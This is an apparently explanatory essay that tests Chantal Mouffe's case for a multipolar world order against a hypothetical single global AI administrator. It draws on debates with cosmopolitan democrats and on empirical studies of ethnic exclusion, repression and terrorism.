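# Mouffe's case for a multipolar world, applied to a single global AI administrator

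## Key terms and the case to be tested

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist who taught for many years at the University of Westminster, holds that conflict is a permanent part of political life. She became known through *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), written with Ernesto Laclau, and turned to world order in the 2000s. She argues that when one power dominates the world and presents one model of government as the only rational one, its opponents have no legitimate way to dissent, and violent conflict becomes more likely. She thinks a world of several large regional powers that accept one another would be safer. Her writings on world order do not discuss artificial intelligence, but a world administered by a single AI system would be about as unified as a political order can get, which makes it a hard and unusually pure test of her argument.

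### The debate she entered

Mouffe was writing against a widespread belief that liberal democracy had won. As the Soviet bloc collapsed, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in *Have we reached the end of history?* (1989) that mankind's ideological evolution might have ended, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He meant a victory mainly in ideas, but for a while the number of democratic governments seemed to support him too. Archibugi (2004), in *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, gives 41 democratic states for 1974, 76 for 1990 and about 120 with elected governments when he wrote. The thesis still has defenders. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* argues that no serious competitor has since captured people's imagination.

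A second group, including Daniele Archibugi and David Held, wanted to go further. In the early 1990s they developed the project of "cosmopolitan democracy", which would extend democratic rule beyond the state. People would be citizens of both their own country and the world, and a world parliament would give them some say as world citizens. Archibugi also criticized Western governments for respecting the rule of law at home and breaking it abroad, and scholars for counting new democracies while ignoring the undemocratic international system in which those democracies had to operate.

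Mouffe (2004), in *Cosmopolitan democracy or multipolar world order?*, argues for a plural world order. She thinks Fukuyama's admirers and the cosmopolitans both assume that the Western form of life is the best one and that moral progress means spreading it. Mouffe (2008), in *Which world order*, objects that Western politicians and thinkers expect other societies to adopt democracy and human rights in their Western European or North American form, and treat those that don't as morally suspect. This is a fair criticism of much 1990s rhetoric, but it is less fair to Archibugi, who wanted to judge each political system against its own history.

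### Conflict, and what people do with it

Mouffe distinguishes "the political" from "politics". "The political" is the possibility of antagonism, which she takes to be present in every human society. "Politics" is the practices and institutions that create order among people who may always come into conflict. In a country where two language groups have shared schools and shops for decades without trouble, the possibility that they will one day fight over language belongs to the political. The school boards, the language law and the reserved seats in parliament belong to politics. In *Thinking the World Politically* (2014), Mouffe told the interviewer Martin Oppelt that people encounter the political only in some form of politics.

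Antagonism is conflict between enemies, who deny each other's legitimacy. Agonism is conflict between adversaries, who may fight each other's ideas fiercely but accept each other's right to defend them. A government and an opposition are adversaries if they campaign to repeal each other's laws and leave office when they lose. They become enemies if the government outlaws the opposition as traitors and the opposition takes up arms, even if their disagreement about the laws has not changed. In *Democracy in a Multipolar World*, Mouffe (2009) argues that the task of democratic politics is to keep conflict agonistic, because she believes it cannot be abolished.

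Mouffe's use of "antagonism" is not entirely consistent. *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* also describes agonism as one of two forms that a deeper antagonism can take, so "antagonism" names both the general category and one of the forms within it. It is clearer to call the underlying possibility "the political" and to keep "antagonism" for the open struggle between enemies.

An adversary is also more than a competitor. As Mouffe wrote in *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar* (2010), liberals tend to picture politics as a neutral field on which rival elites compete for office without changing the relations of power, whereas adversaries want to change those relations. She complains that elections between a centre-left and a centre-right that agree on economic policy resemble a choice between Pepsi-Cola and Coca-Cola. She has in mind a legitimate channel for dissent, meaning a recognised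 way to oppose an order, with some prospect of changing it, that does not make the person who uses it an enemy of that order. A vote or a complaints office does not by itself meet this standard.

Even in the order she favours, Mouffe still counts as enemies those who reject the shared commitment to liberty and equality on which pluralist democracy is based. Adversaries accept that commitment but argue about what it means. Every order has a line between enemies and adversaries, so Mouffe has to explain why the line in a unified order is in a worse place than hers.

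### Hegemony

In international relations, "hegemon" usually means a state much stronger than the rest. Mouffe uses "hegemony" more broadly, for the temporary dominance of one way of ordering society that excludes others and comes to seem natural. Her usual example is the belief that there is no alternative to neo-liberal globalisation, the spread of free markets and free capital movement. She told Oppelt that left-wing parties came to accept that belief and offered only to manage the system more humanely. Alternatives dropped out of serious discussion without anyone having to forbid them.

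On this view every order is hegemonic, including democratic orders and any order Mouffe would favor. People create an order by making choices that exclude alternatives, and other people can undo it. Calling an order hegemonic in her sense is therefore not a criticism. She objects to orders whose defenders deny that they have excluded anything, because they believe they have simply found the correct answer.

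### Why every "us" needs a "them"

Mouffe's argument rests on the claim that an identity exists only by its difference from something else. Her term for this is the "constitutive outside", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Henry Staten, who coined it to bring together several of Jacques Derrida's ideas. Political identities are collective, so on this account a political "us" exists only by marking off a "them".

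The relation between "us" and "them" need not be hostile. In the example Mouffe gave Oppelt, Catholics and Muslims may simply be different from each other. The relation becomes antagonistic when one side comes to see the other as a threat to its existence, and no one can say in advance which differences will lead to this. Who counts as "them" also varies. Mouffe observes that for Marine Le Pen, on the French right, "they" are usually immigrants and especially Muslims, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, counted immigrants and Muslims among the people and cast multinational corporations and financial powers as "them". Mouffe took the idea that "us" and "them" can always become friend and enemy from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist known as the "Crown Jurist of the Third Reich" for his service to the Nazi regime. She rejects his conclusion that liberal democracy is a contradiction in terms,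 and says that reading him made her less anti-liberal.

If Mouffe is right about identity, a community of all humanity is impossible, because it would be an "us" with no "them". Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, disagrees. He argues that even if a person becomes a self only through the recognition of other people, it is a fallacy of composition to infer that a group needs another group, since its members can recognise one another. He also argues that Mouffe confuses difference with otherness. An identity may need a contrast, but that contrast need not be a rival group; humanity might, for instance, define itself against its own past of slavery and war. Abizadeh grants that a shared global identity may face many obstacles, but denies that it is conceptually impossible.

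This objection seems sound within its limits, and Mouffe concedes a lot in her reply to that kind of criticism. She told Oppelt that her premise is a philosophical postulate which nobody can prove, and that she would defend it by what it helps people understand, such as the rise of right-wing populism. The postulate then has to be judged on the evidence that it explains such things. Her case against a unified world can also rest on the weaker claim that a world order would in practice contain groups who saw it as a threat to their way of life. That seems very likely, whatever the truth about identity itself.

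### Three kinds of world order

In a unipolar order, one power and the model it stands for have no equal. Mouffe holds that the world had been unipolar since the end of the Cold War, with the United States as that power. A cosmopolitan order treats all people as citizens under shared universal principles and institutions. A multipolar order has several powers, and in Mouffe's version these are large regional units that accept one another's legitimacy.

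"Unipolar" describes where power lies, and "cosmopolitan" describes the standing that people have, though Mouffe sometimes writes in a way that makes the two easy to confuse. An empire that ruled the whole planet and gave its subjects no rights would be unipolar but not cosmopolitan. The Iraq war of 2003 is a milder case. The United States and Britain were strong enough to invade without international consensus, and Archibugi, a leading cosmopolitan, cites the war as a breach of international law that stronger world institutions might have restrained. He wanted such institutions partly as a check on American power.

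He also denies that cosmopolitan democracy means a world government. He describes a plan that rests on voluntary and revocable alliances, with the means of force held by several parties and controlled by courts. He says it aims to move international politics from antagonism to agonism, and cites Mouffe for the idea. Mouffe answers that the world could be politically unified only under the hegemony of a central power, so a cosmopolitan order would turn out to be unipolar once built. She has to argue for that conclusion, because it is not part of the meaning of "cosmopolitan democracy".

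### The global AI administrator

In this report, a global AI administrator is one AI system, or one centrally directed group of AI systems, that makes or controls the main decisions of government worldwide, including those on taxes, policing, property law and where to build dams. "Controls" includes cases where human ministers still sign the orders but cannot in practice refuse them. A million copies of a model count as one centrally directed group if they all follow one plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is a broader concept because the agency could be a human government.

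Such an administrator is unipolar by definition. It would also be cosmopolitan if it gave everyone on Earth the same rights, but not if it ran the world for the benefit of one country or company.

International regulation of AI differs from government by a single global AI administrator because states make rules about a technology and continue to govern themselves. Mouffe takes two terms from the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who had adapted them from Hobbes. States form a pact of association when they agree to settle disputes without force, and a pact of submission when they place themselves under a common power that can compel them. A treaty that limited the training of AI models and provided for inspections would be close to a pact of association. An agency with troops to enforce the limits would move towards a pact of submission, but it would still be a human body with authority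 over one industry.

A state with much better AI than its rivals might dominate trade and war, but it would not be a single global administrator, because other governments would still write their own laws, form alliances and sometimes say no. The distinction is blurred, though. If the ministries of a hundred countries came to run on one foreign system and could no longer work without it, their independence might be a formality, and the system would in effect be an administrator.

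Applying Mouffe's argument to an AI administrator is a reconstruction. The closest she comes to discussing one is a passage where she calls it futile to imagine a world system under the rule of Reason, with power relations neutralised. This "Reign of Reason", she writes, could only be a screen for a dominant power that would treat any disagreement as "an illegitimate challenge to its 'rational' leadership". Much of this sounds like an AI administrator, but she was thinking of human rulers who mistake their own interests for those of humanity. An AI system might have no such rulers behind it, and Mouffe does not settle whether that would make it better.

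Mouffe set a precedent for extending her ideas when she took them from domestic democracy to relations between states. She said that she was not strictly "applying" her model, only bringing out similarities between two very different realms. She also noted that adversaries within a democracy share a political community and its basic principles, which the world as a whole lacks. Extending her ideas from states to an AI system needs the same care, and any mistakes in doing so are not hers.

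### A dam and a valley

In this invented case, a global AI administrator plans a dam that will serve 40 million people. Its reservoir will flood a valley, forcing the 60,000 people who live there to move. The administrator offers them compensation that, by its welfare estimate, exceeds what they will lose. They refuse because they hold that the land cannot be traded for money, other land, or anything else.

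Suppose the administrator has made its estimate honestly and competently, and the 40 million really do need the dam. Suppose too that doubling the offer would not move the valley dwellers, because they deny that any sum can settle the matter. The administrator can count their attachment to the land as a very large cost, but doing so still treats the land as something that has a price. This is close to what Mouffe means by a conflict that cannot have a rational solution.

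France's nuclear tests at Mururoa, in the South Pacific, in the mid-1990s caused a real dispute with some of the same features. Archibugi points out that France, an old democracy, made the decision by its normal procedures. The French public received the supposed gain in security, while the communities of the South Pacific bore the environmental harm and were not part of the public that decided. His remedy is to let everyone affected by a decision take part in it. That would not be enough in the valley. The 60,000 already live under the same administrator as the 40 million, and if both groups voted on the dam, the valley would very probably lose.

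If the administrator then treats the refusal as an error to correct or an obstacle to remove, it is treating the valley dwellers as enemies, however gently it moves them. To treat them as adversaries, it would have to leave them a real chance to stop the dam or change the plan.

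## Mouffe's argument against a unified world order

Mouffe has written several essays on world order. Two of them, from 2009 and 2010, together yield this argument against a unified world, though she does not number its steps:

1. Every political order is hegemonic. It rests on power and excludes other orders that people could have built instead.
2. A unipolar or cosmopolitan order presents one model as the only rational one.
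3. Opposition to that order therefore has no legitimate form.
4. Opposition without legitimate channels tends to become antagonistic, and often violent.
5. Several powers that recognised one another's legitimacy would leave such channels open.

She concludes that a world of several powers would still have conflict, but that it would less often be antagonistic. Because this is a claim about likelihood, neither one war between two regional powers nor ten quiet years under a single power would refute it.

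### From hegemony to violence

Premise 1 comes from the theory of hegemony that Mouffe developed with Laclau. In her words, "things could always have been otherwise". In international finance, for example, the system that the Allies agreed on at Bretton Woods in 1944 let governments restrict the movement of capital across borders, and for decades many did. By the 1990s, many finance ministers saw free movement of capital as common sense. Each arrangement favoured some people over others and looked normal while it lasted.

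The premise also applies to the regional powers Mouffe prefers, so it matters here mainly because it means the rulers of a unified world could not truthfully claim to have excluded nobody's way of life.

On premise 2, Mouffe objects that Western governments accept only one kind of democracy, with multi-party elections, individualistic human rights and free markets. She thinks they confuse these institutions with the purpose they serve. Following the philosopher Raimundo Panikkar, she argues that human rights protect the dignity of the person in Western societies. Other societies may protect it by other means, and may care more about community than about individual liberty. Panikkar calls such means "homeomorphic equivalents" of human rights because they serve the same purpose.

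The premise describes American policy around the Iraq war fairly well. It is weaker as a claim about all unified orders, because a dominant power might want only tribute and not care how its subjects govern themselves. Mouffe also applies it to every version of cosmopolitan democracy, though it fits Archibugi's version poorly.

The step to premise 3 depends on what Mouffe calls politics "in the moral register". People who think their model is the only decent one tend to see its opponents as backward or evil, and so don't look for a compromise with them. Her example from domestic politics is the *cordon sanitaire*, the refusal of mainstream European parties to work with the far right. She calls the xenophobia of far-right parties unacceptable, but she thinks the label "extreme right" lumps neo-Nazis together with much milder populists and lets mainstream politicians condemn a movement without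 asking why people vote for it. In world politics, she argues, the same habit leads people to treat societies that reject Western democracy as "enemies of civilization".

Read literally, premise 3 is false even of the period Mouffe was writing about. France and Germany openly opposed the Iraq war at the United Nations and remained American allies. But they had no prospect of stopping the war, and premise 3 is better read as a claim about that lack of power. Archibugi describes a similar case at the 2001 Genoa summit of the G8, a group of leading powers. Protesters carried banners reading "You G8, we 6 billion", and he notes that the leaders could fairly have replied that voters had elected them, and asked who had elected the protesters. A Senegalese farmer could march in Genoa but could not vote in any election that could remove a G8 leader.

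Mouffe's claim that a unified world is dangerous depends on premise 4. She argues that within a country, voters who see no real choice between the main parties may turn to nationalist, religious or ethnic movements, whose demands leave less room for bargaining. She sees the same process internationally. She blames the lack of political channels for challenging neo-liberal globalisation for the spread of movements that entirely reject the established order, and she explains terrorism as a product of the unipolar world. A writer for Telos Press accepts her warnings about unipolarity but rejects her explanation of terrorism. There is some reason to doubt that explanation, because the IRA and the Red Army Faction were killing people while the world still had two superpowers.

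Each step in the premise can also occur without the next. People can deny an order's legitimacy without turning to violence. Gandhi, for example, denied that Britain had any right to rule India, but led a movement committed to non-violence. People with no channel for opposition may also give up, and Mouffe herself says that too much consensus leads to apathy. She therefore needs to explain when blocked opposition leads to apathy and when it leads to violence, but she gives illustrations rather than a rule.

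Premise 5 follows from Mouffe's view that there will always be hegemony, so the remedy is to have several hegemonic powers. She doesn't say much about how this would keep channels open. Presumably people who rejected one model could point to another that worked elsewhere, and a government under pressure from one power could turn to a second. Thaler's *The Illusion of Purity* (2010) quotes a passage from *On the Political* (2005) in which Mouffe says that the obstacles to a multipolar order are only empirical, while the cosmopolitan project also has faulty theoretical premises. Empirical obstacles could still make a multipolar order impossible.

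### What she takes from Carl Schmitt

Mouffe takes the word "pluriverse" from Schmitt. In contrast to "universe", it means that the political world consists of many units that nobody can merge into one. Allan Dreyer Hansen's *Multipolarity or cosmopolitanism?* (2014) traces her preference for a multipolar world to Schmitt as well, who thought a world with several powers was more likely to avoid violent conflict than a world with only one.

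Mouffe also takes from Schmitt a warning about wars in the name of humanity. Smoleński, in *Chantal Mouffe vs. Carl Schmitt*, cites his remark that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", and explains that Mouffe's side reads it as exposing particular interests presented as universal values. A government that says it is fighting for humanity also puts its enemy outside humanity, so it has less reason to spare him or bargain with him than in a war over a border, where the two sides can later make peace. Thaler connects this to Mouffe's theory of identity. Humanity has no aliens to define itself against, so those who speak for it must find their "them" among other human beings.

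The warning is a good reason to distrust leaders who claim to fight for everyone, but it gives little reason to expect gentler wars from leaders who claim to fight only for their own people. Germany fought its war in eastern Europe from 1941 for race and territory, under the regime that Schmitt had served, and it was as merciless as any war in history. Hansen adds that Schmitt relied on the idea he attacked, because he had to use humanity as a standard to complain that wars for humanity are especially inhuman.

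Mouffe rejects Schmitt's view of life inside the state. Schmitt held that a people had to be homogeneous to govern itself, which left little room for organised opposition, whereas Mouffe wants a great deal of it. She adds the adversary to his division of the political world into friends and enemies. But she keeps his insistence that people should draw the line between friend and enemy on political rather than moral grounds.

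### Bobbio's three stages

Norberto Bobbio wanted to bring states out of what Hobbes called the state of nature, in which nobody can enforce a promise. Mouffe reports that Bobbio's scheme has three stages. In the polemical stage, states settle their conflicts only by force. A pact of association takes them to the agonistic stage, in which they negotiate, and a pact of submission takes them to the pacific stage, in which a common judge can enforce what they have agreed. Bobbio thought the United Nations was a great step towards the pacific stage, but it still had no means of enforcing its rulings.

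Hobbes had denied that states could make either pact, and the sovereign he imagined within a state was an autocrat. Bobbio wanted the world's judge to be democratic, and he wanted democratic states to set it up by democratic procedures. He saw that this was circular, because states could become fully democratic only in a democratic international society, which itself needed democratic states. He took hope from the growing number of democracies.

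Mouffe's objection applies whether or not he was too hopeful. She argues that a judge with a monopoly of force would be a global hegemon, even if states created it democratically. It would impose Western democracy everywhere in the name of universalism and provoke the societies whose values it had made illegitimate.

The first half of this argument is hard to deny, since a body that can compel every state on Earth is a dominant power, whatever its founders call it. But it doesn't follow that the body would impose a Western model. If each country had become democratic in its own way, there might be nothing to impose. Hansen, whose theory of hegemony is much the same as Mouffe's, suspects that she has changed what she means by the word. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, a group was hegemonic when it managed for a time to speak for the whole, and others could always challenge it. In her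 writings on world order, he argues, "hegemony" means little more than domination by the strongest. The claim that every order is hegemonic is plausible in the earlier sense, but in that sense it doesn't show that one power must dominate a united world.

Mouffe also accepts a monopoly of force within a state. Every state she has lived in had one, and she thinks agonistic politics can flourish under it. She can consistently treat the world differently because it lacks what she calls the "conflictual consensus" of a democracy, the shared principles whose meaning adversaries dispute. This is why she cautions that she is drawing a parallel with her domestic theory, not strictly applying it.

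This caution weakens Mouffe's argument. If regional powers share no basic principles, "agonistic" must mean less between them than it does within a democracy. It means roughly what it meant for Bobbio, that they negotiate and do not attack one another. Her evidence from European party politics also counts for less, because it comes from countries with shared commitments that the world lacks.

Mouffe wants to replace the pact of submission with many pacts of association, "pragmatic multilateral agreements which will always remain precarious and contingent". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, limited American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years with no superior power enforcing it, before the United States withdrew in 2002. Mouffe accepts that institutions are needed to regulate international relations, as long as they leave room for pluralism and don't require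 a single centre of power.

### Power, certainty and closed channels

Mouffe writes as if, in a world with one dominant power, that power would also claim to have the only rational model and its opponents would have no legitimate way to resist. But each of these three conditions can occur without the other two.

| Condition | A case where it occurs alone | Why the other two are absent |
|---|---|---|
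| Concentrated power | New Zealand in the 1970s, where one party at a time governed through a single chamber with no codified constitution | The governing party treated its programme as one of several, and voters removed it in 1972 and again in 1975 |
| A claim to unique rationality | The American technocracy movement of the 1930s, which held that only engineers could run the economy rationally | The movement never governed, and anyone could argue with it |
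| Missing channels for dissent | A country split among rival warlords who rule by force and preach no doctrine | No warlord dominates the rest, and none claims to have found the right way to govern |

The conditions do make one another more likely. A dominant power hears less criticism, so it may find it easier to believe it is right. People who are certain they are right see little point in protecting those who disagree. With only one power in the world, dissenters also have nowhere else to go. But these are tendencies, and institutions can weaken them, as elections did in New Zealand.

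On Mouffe's account, the missing channels produce the violence. The other two conditions are dangerous mainly because they tend to close channels. If so, much of her argument would not apply to a unified order that kept real channels open, and it would give little support to a multipolar order whose regions each crushed dissent. A global AI administrator would have concentrated power by definition, but its design and the institutions around it would determine whether it claimed to be uniquely rational and whether people could oppose it with some chance of success.

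### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans can accept that conflict is permanent and still deny that world institutions would shut out dissent. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, Archibugi and Held define their project as an attempt to create democratic government at several levels, from local to global. Citizens would take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from the governments of their own states". A Russian or an American who opposed a world policy would then have a channel they lack today, since they would not first have to win over their own government. Archibugi and Held expect this to grow out of many separate reforms and say they never meant to offer a single recipe.

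Archibugi wants institutions that let people pursue conflicting interests without war. He does not think that global citizenship would end those conflicts. His example is the civil war in Sierra Leone. If diamond traders in Antwerp, Moscow or New York helped to keep the war going, an international scheme to certify the origin of diamonds could reduce the fighting. He also argues that a country can lose influence by staying out of a larger union. Finland can press its concerns inside the European Union, but Norway cannot, because its voters twice rejected membership.

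He also argues that hostility between states helps governments suppress opposition at home, which bears directly on premise 5. Erasmus suspected in the sixteenth century that princes spread rumours of war with the Turks in order to fleece their subjects. During the Cold War, governments used the foreign threat to prevent democracy in the East and to limit it in the West. If he is right, a world of several powers might open channels for opposition between regions while closing them within each one.

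The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas disagrees with Mouffe about reason. He belongs to the "deliberative democracy" school, which holds that citizens who argue under fair procedures can reach decisions from an impartial point of view. In a 1996 passage that Mouffe quotes, he warns that if questions of justice can never rise above the outlooks of competing ways of life, politics will look much as Schmitt described it. Mouffe would reply that Schmitt was right on this point. When Habermas writes about democracy beyond the nation-state, he has the European Union particularly in mind. Archibugi and Held explain that democratic procedures there come to include people from outside a state as well as inside it.

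The European Union offers evidence for both sides. Parties that want to weaken or abolish it sit in its parliament, and Britain left peacefully through a legal procedure after its voters chose to leave. So an order above the state can give its opponents a real channel for dissent. But the channel that worked for Britain was leaving, and no country could leave an order that covered the whole world.

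Mouffe and Archibugi also disagree about what cosmopolitans want. Archibugi says that Bobbio, Held and Habermas never argued for concentrating coercive power globally. Mouffe seems to be right about Bobbio. She quotes him as saying that the pacific stage is complete only when the judge has coercive power, and that the pact gives legitimate force to that judge alone. But her objection doesn't apply to Archibugi's own plan, in which several bodies would hold the means of force under the control of courts.

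Under that plan, courts that could not compel the United States would leave American dominance in place, while courts that could would look a lot like Bobbio's judge. Archibugi tries to avoid this problem by supposing that states often obey shared rules even when nobody can force them to. They often do, but great powers are least likely to obey when the issue matters most to them. Archibugi and Held concede that governments have not adopted most of the proposals of the past two decades, and that international criminal justice has concentrated on people whom no great power protects.

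Allocating votes is also a problem. Archibugi calculates that in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, states with 5 per cent of the world's people can form a majority. If votes followed population, six countries (China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia) would together have a stable majority. He counts temporary majorities among the core values of democracy. A small nation that lost every vote in a world parliament would be represented but have no prospect of changing anything that mattered to it.

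### Enemies of a good order

Hansen, in an early conference draft, accepts that pursuing one global model would probably arouse strong resistance, but he denies that this counts against the model. On Mouffe's own theory, every order has enemies, and those of a democratic order are the people who reject liberty and equality. If provoking enemies were enough to condemn an order, it would condemn democracy within states too. Hansen's point is sound, as the American Civil War illustrates. Lincoln's election in 1860, on a platform of keeping slavery out of the western territories, led seven slave states to secede before he took office, but neither their secession nor the war that followed showed that the slaveholders were right.

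Hansen responds similarly to Mouffe's claim that interventions by international bodies deny citizens the right to govern themselves. He says that such interventions usually target governments that already deny their citizens this right, and that anyone who condemns Western abuses has to appeal to values that hold beyond the West. He does not favour armed intervention as things stand, because no institution could carry it out legitimately. He accepts that a multipolar order might be the best arrangement for now, but rejects making it the goal.

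His objection shows that an order isn't wrong just because it provokes enemies. But Mouffe can rely on her weaker claim that conflicts are less likely to become antagonistic in a plural world, which can be true even if the unified order has the better values. Someone deciding between the two orders would then have to weigh justice against the risk of violence, and would need to know how much the risk differed.

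The two orders would also differ in whom they made into enemies. Hansen suggests that a democratic world order could define its "them" as the people who refuse democratic rules, and would not have to speak for humanity as a whole. A party that accepts elections but puts social harmony above individual rights would be suspect from the start in the unipolar world Mouffe describes. In Hansen's order, it could make its case but would have to show that its idea of harmony left everyone free and equal.

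## Evidence on whether blocked dissent turns violent

Premise 4 is that opposition without legitimate channels tends to become antagonistic and often violent. If that is true, groups with no way to change the order they live under should fight more often than groups of similar size, wealth and history that have one. Evidence that they don't, or that governments that close every channel face the least violence, would cast doubt on the premise. A single uprising, or a single population that submits quietly, is weak evidence either way.

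Mouffe also applies the premise that blocked dissent turns violent to the whole world, which researchers cannot compare with a similar case. There is little evidence at that scale, and most of what researchers know comes from studying groups within states. Researchers also measure different kinds of violence, which do not necessarily increase or decrease together. For example, a government may suffer few terrorist attacks for decades and then face a civil war.

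### Terrorism after 2001

Mouffe's own example is the terrorism in the years after 11 September 2001, which she blames on the unipolar world. A critic in Telos Press' *Terror and Solidarity* rejects this explanation, asking why it would apply to Britain, where people could still organise politically.

Britain is a good test. In May 2005 George Galloway, whom the Labour Party had expelled over his statements on the Iraq war, won a seat in parliament from Labour on an anti-war platform. Two months later four men killed 52 people with bombs in London, and their leader left a video blaming Western governments for violence against Muslims. Mouffe could reply that dissent was still blocked, because Galloway's election did not bring the troops home. But millions of other Britons who opposed the war could not stop it either, and almost none of them turned to violence, so something besides blocked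 dissent has to explain the four who did. The Telos critic points to the politics of the terrorist movements, including their religious aims and, in some cases, their anti-Semitism, which Mouffe does not discuss.

The critic also doubts that her explanation covers Palestinian suicide bombers or Iraqi insurgents. Foreign occupation is an obvious rival explanation in both cases, and it can produce violence without a unipolar world. Afghans fought a Soviet occupation through the 1980s, and suicide bombers killed 241 American and 58 French servicemen in Beirut in 1983, when there were still two superpowers. After 1990 the United States was the dominant power and also had troops in Saudi Arabia, and later in Afghanistan and Iraq, so it is hard to separate anger at its dominance from anger at its military presence.

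Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler, in *Regime Types and Terrorism*, tested a related idea on 159 countries between 1970 and 2012. Allies of the United States suffered about three times as many transnational attacks as otherwise similar countries. The difference disappeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times, though they advise caution because their foreign-policy measures vary little. Their method also removes the effects of anything that affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. The results therefore bear on whether America's allies are special targets, but not on whether a unipolar world produces more terrorism overall.

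### Ethnic groups shut out of government

The best evidence for premise 4 concerns ethnic groups. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) uses a data set covering every politically relevant ethnic group in the world from 1946 to 2005. Country experts judged how much executive power each group's leaders held in each year. The paper then counts the years in which a rebellion began in the group's name. Only organised armed conflicts with the government that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year count as rebellions, which excludes riots, pogroms and one-sided massacres.

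In the table, a group-year is one group observed for one year.

| Position of the group | Group-years | New rebellions | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone or dominates the government | 3,381 | None, by definition | None |
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy, no central power | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
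| Powerless, without active discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Faces active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Overall, excluded groups rebelled in 0.66 per cent of group-years and included groups in 0.23 per cent. The figure for included groups rises to 0.33 per cent without groups that ruled alone, which had no one to rebel against. Separatists raise the figure for excluded groups, although many of them had left the central government by choice. Excluded groups were still about three times as likely to rebel in the main statistical model, which leaves out groups that ruled alone and controls for national income, population, group size and earlier conflicts. Dropping the separatists did not change the other results.

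The experts looked only at executive power, so a group with votes and members of parliament but no share in the government could count as powerless. This fits the reading of premise 3 as a claim about lack of power. But it also means we can't use the data to measure how much a voice without power would help.

Even groups that faced active discrimination started a rebellion in only 1 per cent of group-years, but at a constant rate such a group would have more than a one in three chance of rebelling within fifty years. Rebellion was more likely if the excluded group was large, had fought before, or lived in a poor country. Mouffe gives no rule for when blocked opposition turns violent, and these results supply part of one.

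Wucherpfennig, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Ethnicity, the State, and the Duration of Civil Wars*, found that exclusion also makes wars harder to end once they have begun. Shared grievances bind a group together and make its fighters more willing to bear losses, while the government finds it harder to accept a settlement after years of defending the exclusion.

### Whether exclusion is the cause

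Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that measures of cultural diversity and grievance failed to predict where civil wars began, while conditions that help guerrillas were fairly good predictors. Those conditions include rough terrain, foreign bases and money, and a government that knows less about the local population than the rebels do. Fearon and Laitin accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but they argue that grievances are too common to single out the countries where war breaks out, and that a small number of fighters can keep an insurgency going where the state is weak.

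Cederman, Wimmer and Min reply that such studies measured the wrong thing, because counting a country's ethnic groups reveals little about who governs it. Switzerland has four national languages, and speakers of several of them share in its government, whereas in apartheid South Africa a white minority governed a black majority. In a separate study of all independent states since 1945, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that ethnically diverse states were no more prone to violent conflict than others. But ethnic politics, including the exclusion of groups from power, predicted civil war about as well as a country's level of economic development did.

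The weak-state explanation and the exclusion explanation can both be right. In the 2010 study, the risk of rebellion fell as countries grew richer, for included and excluded groups alike. Excluded groups had about three times the risk of included groups at every level of income, but in rich countries both risks were so low that the absolute difference was small.

Reverse causation is a harder problem. Exclusion will look more dangerous than it is if governments shut out the groups they expect to rebel, and safer than it is if they share power with the groups they fear most. *Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size* (2020), which covers 575 groups in 181 countries, gives reason to expect both. Mid-sized groups were the most likely to gain a share of power. The proposed explanation is that a government can ignore a very small group at no risk, while a very large one would want too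 much of the spoils.

Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, looked for cases where something other than fear of rebellion had decided which groups were in government. France and Britain ruled their colonies differently, and this affected which groups held power at independence. They used this difference to estimate the effect of inclusion separately from governments' later calculations, and still found that exclusion went with more conflict. The method works only for former colonies, and it assumes that the style of colonial rule affected later wars only by shaping which groups held power. This is a strong assumption, since colonial governments also hardened the divisions between groups.

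The decline in ethnic civil war is consistent with this. In *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Conflict*, Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig (2017) examined whether the political scientist Ted Gurr had correctly predicted the decline and the reasons for it. They found considerable support for attributing it to group rights, regional autonomy and power-sharing, along with democratization and peacekeeping. Because these causes acted together, nobody can say exactly how much inclusion contributed. In *Grievances, Accommodation, and the Decline of Ethnic Violence*, the same researchers add that exclusion has hardly changed in the Middle East.

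### Repression and closed regimes

The most closed countries don't suffer the most terrorism, as they would if blocked dissent simply turned violent. Using a scale from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (complete democracy), Gaibulloev and colleagues found that terrorism peaked at around +2. Partly open regimes just below zero averaged 6.4 domestic attacks a year, and those just above it averaged 13.6. Other things equal, full democracies and strict autocracies had fewer attacks than partly open regimes.

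The researchers explain this by motive and opportunity. People in a strict autocracy have grievances but little chance to organise. In a full democracy, they can organise easily but have less reason to attack anyone. People in a partly open regime often have both grievances and the freedom to act on them, and the regime protects them less well than a democracy does.

Another of their tests separates motive from opportunity. They again compared each country only with itself, and found that moving from the lowest to the highest electoral participation was associated with about 57 per cent fewer domestic attacks. Moving from the weakest to the strongest limits on the executive was associated with more than twice as many. This is some of the better evidence for premise 4, because it suggests that a channel for dissent reduces violence even though other features of democracy make violence easier.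 However, participation had a clear effect only on domestic attacks, and voting falls short of having a real chance to change the order.

Piazza (2015), in *Repression and Terrorism*, comes closest to testing the premise. He examined nine types of repression in 149 countries from 1981 to 2006. The types that closed off nonviolent dissent and added to a group's grievances were associated with more domestic terrorism. The types meant to make terrorism harder or riskier did not discernibly reduce it. These findings don't explain why strict autocracies see little violence, and force may be only part of the reason. Wilson and Piazza (2013), in *Autocracies and Terrorism*, found that single-party regimes had less terrorism than either military regimes or democracies. They think a ruling party has more ways both to buy off its critics and to punish them. A critic who accepts a party post gains some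 influence, but not the right to oppose the party.

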